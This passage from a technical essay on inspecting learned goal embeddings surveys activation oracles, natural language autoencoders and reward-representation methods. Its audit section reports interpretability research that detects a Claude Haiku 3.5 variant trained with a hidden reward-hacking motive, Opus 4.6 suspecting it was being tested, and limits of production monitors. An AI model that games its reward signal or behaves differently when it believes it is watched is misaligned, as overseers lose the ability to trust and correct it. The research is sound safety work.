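Activation oracles are later describers trained on a wider range of tasks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, report that theirs uncovered misaligned goals in specially trained language models, although they had not trained it to do so. This is one of the few findings about goals. But Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found the same problem with shared knowledge. They asked an oracle about topics that Chinese models avoid, but the oracle was built from one of those models, Qwen, and already knew the facts. It answered more readily when it received no activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard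 to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that an oracle could not reliably recognize when a model had changed its reasoning to suit the user's preference.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) replies to Jakkli and colleagues, arguing that some of the poor results came from the scoring. Its authors include Karvonen, who had helped develop the oracles, and Nanda, one of the critics. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, the oracle answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. Its relative preference for "yes" was still informative, because it was stronger for a case of flattery than for a case without it about 83% of the time.

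They also changed the training questions. A language model split each piece of the target's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the average score on their tests, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the score for avoiding false statements rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

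More activations also helped. When asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with 50, and the second score was higher than the underlying model's when it read the full text. This suggests that activations can add information beyond the text, but the evidence is mixed. In an early run, a model trained on the text alone did about as well as an oracle, although Bauer and colleagues don't consider that result reliable. They still find that oracles frequently make things up.

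One of their remedies would also work for a single goal embedding. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. On a task where the oracle had to name a secret word, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an answer. Agreement can't correct a bias that all ten samples share. An inspector could test whether "lamp on" comes from the describer by asking for a caption with no vector, or with the embedding of a scene where the lamp is off. If "lamp on" still appears in these captions, the words are not evidence about the goal.

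### What the audits of Claude found

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several findings from this work and related experiments, and they checked each one with other methods.

| What the captions indicated | How the researchers checked it | Does it concern a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker | Found faulty training data | No, a belief about the user |
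| Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's answer in favor of its own | Traced which internal features affected the answer | No, a stored calculation |
| Opus 4.6 planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" | Edited the caption and watched the rhyme change | Yes, a short-term plan |
| Opus 4.6 represented even numbers as the rewarded answer | Edited "reward" to "penalty" | Partly, an incentive |
| Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested | Made the tests more and less recognizable | No, a belief about its situation |
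| A variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 had a hidden motive | Compared with the motive its makers had trained into it | Yes |

Captions can prompt an investigation, as they did in the Russian case. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation, the captions mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any obvious clue, such as the word "vodka." The researchers suspected somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples of this.

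For the verse, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a caption and made related changes. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This result is stronger evidence than a plausible caption because it connects the caption's words to what the model does next. An engineer could try the same test on a robot by changing "lamp on" to "lamp off" in the caption, adjusting the goal embedding by the difference, and checking whether the robot behaves differently.

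The findings about testing are the most systematic. The researchers captioned 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any caption referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, in which the model never mentioned being tested. It also flagged 26% of problems from a public coding benchmark, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

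Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rates moved in the expected direction, because no one can directly observe whether the model suspected a test. The rates rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rates or left them unchanged.

The comparisons between rates are more informative than the rates themselves. If one caption in a thousand mistakenly referred to an evaluation, the 50-token rule would flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate for ordinary conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer there, but they could be more common in text that resembles a test. The rule can also miss real cases. In a blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly wrote that it might be in a test.

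The clearest finding about a goal comes from a test in which an AI auditor had to find a model's hidden motive. Anthropic had trained the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, which led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Captions of activations from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, while captions from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits.

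Li and colleagues' objection applies here too. The verbalizer started as a copy of the variant, so the secret was already in its weights, and the captions may have drawn on those weights as well as on the activations. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to find the motive wherever it is stored, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what one goal embedding contains, especially if the describer is a separate language model, which may describe a tidy room based on its training rather than the embedding.

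*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term effort to explain neural networks completely, toward work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Since Anthropic does not rely mainly on these captions even with full access to its own models, an engineer should not approve a robot's goal based on a caption alone.

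## Scoring tests: asking whether chosen states count as the goal

Decoding, retrieval, captioning and input optimization all start from the goal embedding and produce something for a person to look at. An inspector can also start from chosen states and test whether each one counts as the goal. These tests can expose a wrong picture or caption. They also work without a generator, whose biases could hide some of the states that count as the goal.

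### Changing one feature at a time

A contrast pair is two states that differ in one feature. To build one for the lamp, the engineer puts the block in the center and photographs the room with the lamp on, then again with it off, changing nothing else. The engineer then encodes both photographs and measures each vector's distance from the goal embedding.

| Lamp on | Lamp off | What follows for this scene |
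|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | The goal doesn't depend on the lamp |
| Accepted | Rejected | The goal requires the lamp to be on |
| Rejected | Accepted | The goal requires the lamp to be off |
| Rejected | Rejected | Something else is wrong with the scene, so the pair reveals little about the lamp |

In the room, both distances are 0, so the goal accepts the lamp being off. The decoder hid this fault by drawing the lamp at 95% brightness, but running the encoder twice reveals it. Testing a pair of photographs also shows when an encoder records the lamp too faintly to matter, because both photographs then fall within the tolerance.

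Changing one thing in the world can change many pixels. Switching off the lamp also darkens the walls, so the darkness might be what causes a rejection. Closing the curtains with the lamp still on would help separate the two effects. The engineer should also photograph the unchanged scene several times, because if the photos' distances from the goal embedding vary by 0.03, a difference of 0.02 could be camera noise.

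A pair applies only to the scene in which the engineer took it. Suppose that switching off the lamp and opening a drawer each move the vector by 0.06 in the same direction. With a tolerance of 0.1, the scene still meets the goal after either change alone, but not after both. For 20 features that are each on or off, testing every feature once takes 21 encodings, including the starting scene. Testing every two-feature change takes another 190, and testing every combination takes 1,048,576 in total.

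### Scoring a bank of states

An inspector can also score a large bank of states, instead of building pairs, and compare the states the goal accepts with those the designer intended. Precision is now the share of accepted states that the designer intended, and recall is the share of intended states that the goal accepts. For captions, the same measures compared a description with the accepted set.

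When all 1,250 states of the room are scored, 50 count as the goal. These include all 25 states the engineer intended, so recall is 100% and precision is 50%. A looser tolerance lowers precision. Recall would fall instead if the encoder recorded every detail.

| Encoder and tolerance | States accepted | Intended states accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's cell only, ε below 1 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 100% |
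| Block's cell only, ε = 1 | 250 | 25 | 10% | 100% |
| Block's cell only, ε = 3 | 1,250 | 25 | 2% | 100% |
| Every detail, ε close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 4% |

For a robot with a camera, the bank can only be a sample. A random sample works well if the accepted states are common enough. A sample of 200 random room states has about a 1.8% chance of containing none of the accepted states with the lamp off. If accepted states are much rarer, the inspector has to add near misses deliberately, and the precision then depends on which states are in the bank. For the same goal, a bank with all 25 intended states and only five of the accepted lamp-off states would give a precision of 83%.

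A bank can also miss the fault completely. A bank recorded with the lamp always on contains 625 of the room's states. The goal accepts 25 of them, all intended, so precision and recall are both 100%. The inspector has to think of the lamp before a bank or a pair can test it. Lists of a simulator's variables, past failures and the closest matches from the agent's own runs can suggest features to vary, but a feature that nobody thinks of and that never varies in the recordings will stay untested.

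### Maps of small worlds

When a world has only a few dimensions, an inspector can score all of it and draw the result as a map. Nasiriany and colleagues drew similar maps for LEAP in a simple navigation task with a U-shaped wall. They used the agent's value function V(s, g, t), which predicts how close to goal g the policy will end if it starts in state s and has t steps. A value of 0 predicts that the policy will reach the goal exactly, and a more negative value predicts that it will end farther away.

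Each map fixed the starting state and colored every goal by its value. The area of high value generally stopped at the wall and shrank when fewer steps were left. These maps show which goals the agent is predicted to reach from one place. A map that instead fixed the goal g and colored every state s would show, with many steps left, where the agent can start and still reach g. With no steps left, V is the negative distance from s to g, so that map would show the accepted set.

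Scores mean little for images no camera could record. Nasiriany and colleagues concluded that LEAP's planner exploited the value function when it searched over raw pixels, so a bank should contain photographs or simulator states rather than arbitrary images.

### Measuring the hand position

Some features, such as the position of a robot's hand, vary continuously, so the inspector needs to know the smallest difference the goal embedding captures. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) studies this for world models that plan by latent distance. In its stacking task, a run succeeds if the cube is within 4 cm of its position in the goal state and the hand is within 2 cm of its position in that state.

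They first tested whether the vectors record the hand position to within the 2 cm tolerance. They fitted a linear regression from vectors to hand positions and measured its error on images they hadn't used for training. The median error was 3.2 cm for LeWM, and 3.10, 2.10 and 4.02 cm for three pretrained image encoders, all above the tolerance.

To improve this, they added a term to the training loss. A linear layer W tries to recover a physical quantity p, such as the hand position, from both the encoded vector z and the world model's predicted vector ẑ, and training also minimizes

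‖Wz − p‖² + ‖Wẑ − p‖²

They discard the layer after training, so the planner still uses only latent distance. Training LeWM this way on the hand position cut the median error to 0.14 cm.

Success rose by 3 to 5 percentage points on four tasks when they trained on the right quantities.

| Task | Quantities that helped most | Success before | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | Hand and cubes | 30.1% | +5.05 |
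| Inserting a coffee pod | Pod only | 34.0% | +3.90 |
| Moving a cube | Cube only | 68.5% | +3.40 |
| Pushing a block (PushT) | Pusher and block | 91.5% | +3.50 |

Each figure comes from 2,000 trials but only one training run per model. Five stacking models trained on both quantities, with different weights and random seeds, improved by 1.35 to 11.35 points.

The goal may still accept as wide a range of hand positions as before, even though the readout improved. Suppose one number in a vector is the hand's offset from its target in centimeters, divided by 100. A regression can multiply this number by 100 and recover the offset exactly. But each centimeter of offset adds only 0.01 to the latent distance, so with a tolerance of 0.1, the goal accepts any hand position up to 10 cm away. Hara and Suzuki point out that their loss rewards accurate readouts but has no term for how much a physical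 difference changes the latent distance.

Hara and Suzuki's results show that readout can improve while success falls. Training on the cubes alone made the hand easier to read from the predicted vectors, but success fell by 7.86 points in trials where only the hand had to move. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, training on the hand cut the readout error from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, while success fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. They suspected that the latent distance was responsible and tried two ways of reweighting it. Neither restored the original success rate, so the cause remains unknown.

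An inspector can test the distance directly with contrast pairs in which the hand moves by 1, 2 or 3 cm and nothing else moves. The other quantities need their own pairs, because improving one can make another worse. When Hara and Suzuki trained the stacking model on the hand alone, the readout error for the bottom cube, which the hand never touches, rose from 0.96 to 3.49 cm.

They also built a real bank of states, but used it to test their own definition of success. For each of 2,000 goals, they drew 200 states from other recordings and counted how many met that definition.

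| Rule | States from other recordings that passed |
|---|---|
| Stacking: cube within 4 cm and hand within 2 cm | 0.15% |
| Coffee: pod within 4 cm | 24.6% |
| Coffee: pod within 4 cm and hand within 2 cm | 4.7% |

The pod rule was presumably loose because every recording ends with the pod in the machine, so the pod's position hardly distinguishes one goal from another. Even a rule based on named quantities can therefore accept more than its designer expects. Running the same 400,000 comparisons through the latent distance would show how often the planner's criterion for a match gives a different result from the benchmark's.

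### Goals with a stated shape

A designer can also make the goal easier to read from the start. Two years after LEAP, Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, replaced the single goal state with a probability distribution over states. The agent's reward for a state is the logarithm of its probability. For a Gaussian distribution, leaving out a constant, this gives

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

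where μ is the ideal state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which determines how much each kind of deviation costs. States with a reward above any chosen cut-off form an ellipsoid around μ, or an unbounded region if some variable has no weight.

If s consists of named variables, a person can read the goal from these numbers. For the room, let s be the block's row, the block's column and the lamp, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Suppose Σ⁻¹ has weights of 1, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The lamp's weight is 0, so the goal doesn't depend on it, and the engineer can see this without scoring any states. Raising the weight to 8 would give a dark lamp a penalty of 4, the same as for a block in the corner.

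Off-diagonal entries can express relationships, such as keeping an item near a box wherever the box is. A mixture of several Gaussians can express alternatives. For the robot with two doors, it could put one peak at each door instead of a single peak at the wall between them. In principle, any reward that depends only on the state can be written as a distribution with probability proportional to e^r(s), but a particular family of distributions covers only some of these rewards.

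The numbers can still come from biased examples. Nasiriany and colleagues fitted their distributions to 30 to 50 examples of success. If the lamp is on in every example, its variance is close to zero and its weight is huge, so the goal requires the lamp to be on even if the designer doesn't care about it. If the lamp is on in half of them, the mean is 0.5 and the weight is 4, but on and off get the same penalty of 0.5, so the goal favors neither. An inspector therefore has to read the mean and the weight together.

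A Gaussian also has no boundary, so someone still has to choose the cut-off. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) includes a truncated Gaussian, which has zero probability outside a stated set and so builds the boundary into the goal.

None of this makes learned features readable. For camera images, Nasiriany and colleagues put the Gaussian in the latent space of a variational autoencoder and note that choosing its parameters by hand may be practically impossible. An inspector would see how much each latent variable can vary, but not whether any of them represents the lamp.

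### A reward for every state

Other agents use a goal vector that implies a reward for every state. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced the method, called forward-backward representations. It trains two networks without any rewards. The backward network B turns a state into a vector. The forward network F takes the current state, an action and a goal vector z, and its output satisfies

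F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s′) ≈ how much time the agent will spend in s′ if it pursues z

Here time in the near future counts for more, and the estimate is relative to how common s′ is in the training data. In each state, the policy picks the action with the largest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. A user can then build goal vectors for many kinds of request:

| Request | Goal vector z |
|---|---|
| Reach state g | B(g) |
| Reach the nearer of g and h | B(g) + B(h) |
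| Reach g but avoid h | B(g) − λB(h), where λ sets the penalty |
| Maximize a reward r | Average of r(s)B(s) over the training states |

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, who used the method on a real humanoid robot, give the reward that a vector z implies:

r_z(s) = B(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ z

where C is the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the training states. Training often pushes C toward the identity matrix, as in the variant that *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes, and the formula then simplifies to B(s)ᵀz.

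An inspector can use this formula to score a bank of states, including states that the agent should avoid. The chosen goal state may not score highest. For example, if B(g) = (1, 0) and another state has the vector (2, 1), the simplified formula gives the goal a reward of 1 and the other state a reward of 2. No state can score higher than the goal if all the vectors have the same length.

The implied reward can also differ from the reward the engineer requested. Suppose B records only which of the 25 cells contains the block, with a 1 for that cell and 0 for the others, and all 1,250 states are equally common in training. The engineer asks for a reward of 1 when the block is in the center with the lamp on, and 0 otherwise. The center entry of z is then 25/1,250 = 0.02 and each diagonal entry of C is 0.04, so the implied reward for the center is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5.

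| State | Requested reward | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Block in the center, lamp on | 1 | 0.5 |
| Block in the center, lamp off | 0 | 0.5 |
| Block elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the two columns shows that the lamp has disappeared from the goal. Touati and Ollivier prove that this happens in general. If F is trained as well as possible for a given B, the policy is optimal for the closest reward that a weighted sum of B's outputs can express. A reward uncorrelated with those outputs, such as +1 for the lamp on and −1 for off, therefore has the same effect as a reward of zero everywhere.

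They also prove that if the requested and implied rewards differ by at most e, the policy's total reward falls short of the best possible by at most 2e/(1 − γ), where γ, which is below 1, is the factor that discounts each later step. In the room e is 0.5, so the bound is 1/(1 − γ). No policy could collect more reward than that, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this goal.

Short vectors also blur nearby states together. In a four-room grid maze, Touati and Ollivier found that an agent with 25 numbers per vector often stopped right next to its goal. Their map of each position's value was sharper with 75 numbers.

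Comparing rewards helps only if the engineer wrote a reward that mentions the lamp. If the engineer supplied a single goal state instead, the inspector needs a contrast pair, unless B's inputs already show whether the goal depends on the lamp. In a Ms. Pacman experiment, Touati and Ollivier gave B only the player's position, so no goal vector could depend on anything else. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid, Meta Motivo, whose state covers only its own body. A goal for this agent can specify a pose or a speed, but not a lamp.

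Meta Motivo's behavior can also depend on more than the goal vector, because its training favors movements that resemble recordings of people. Across 45 rewards, its score averaged 61% of that of agents trained separately for each reward, but human raters found its movements more natural in 83% of cases and the other agents' movements more natural in only 4%. Tirinzoni and colleagues conclude that the recordings compensate for what the reward functions leave unspecified. A viewer could therefore wrongly credit the goal vector for the humanoid's sensible movements.

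BFM-Zero's policy likewise maximizes a sum of three terms:

F(s, a, z)ᵀz + λ_D Q_D + λ_R Q_R

Q_D favors human-like movement and Q_R penalizes unsafe states, such as joints at their limits. An inspector who ranks poses by r_z alone therefore ignores two of the three terms, and the robot may settle into a pose with a lower implied reward because that pose is safer or more human-like.
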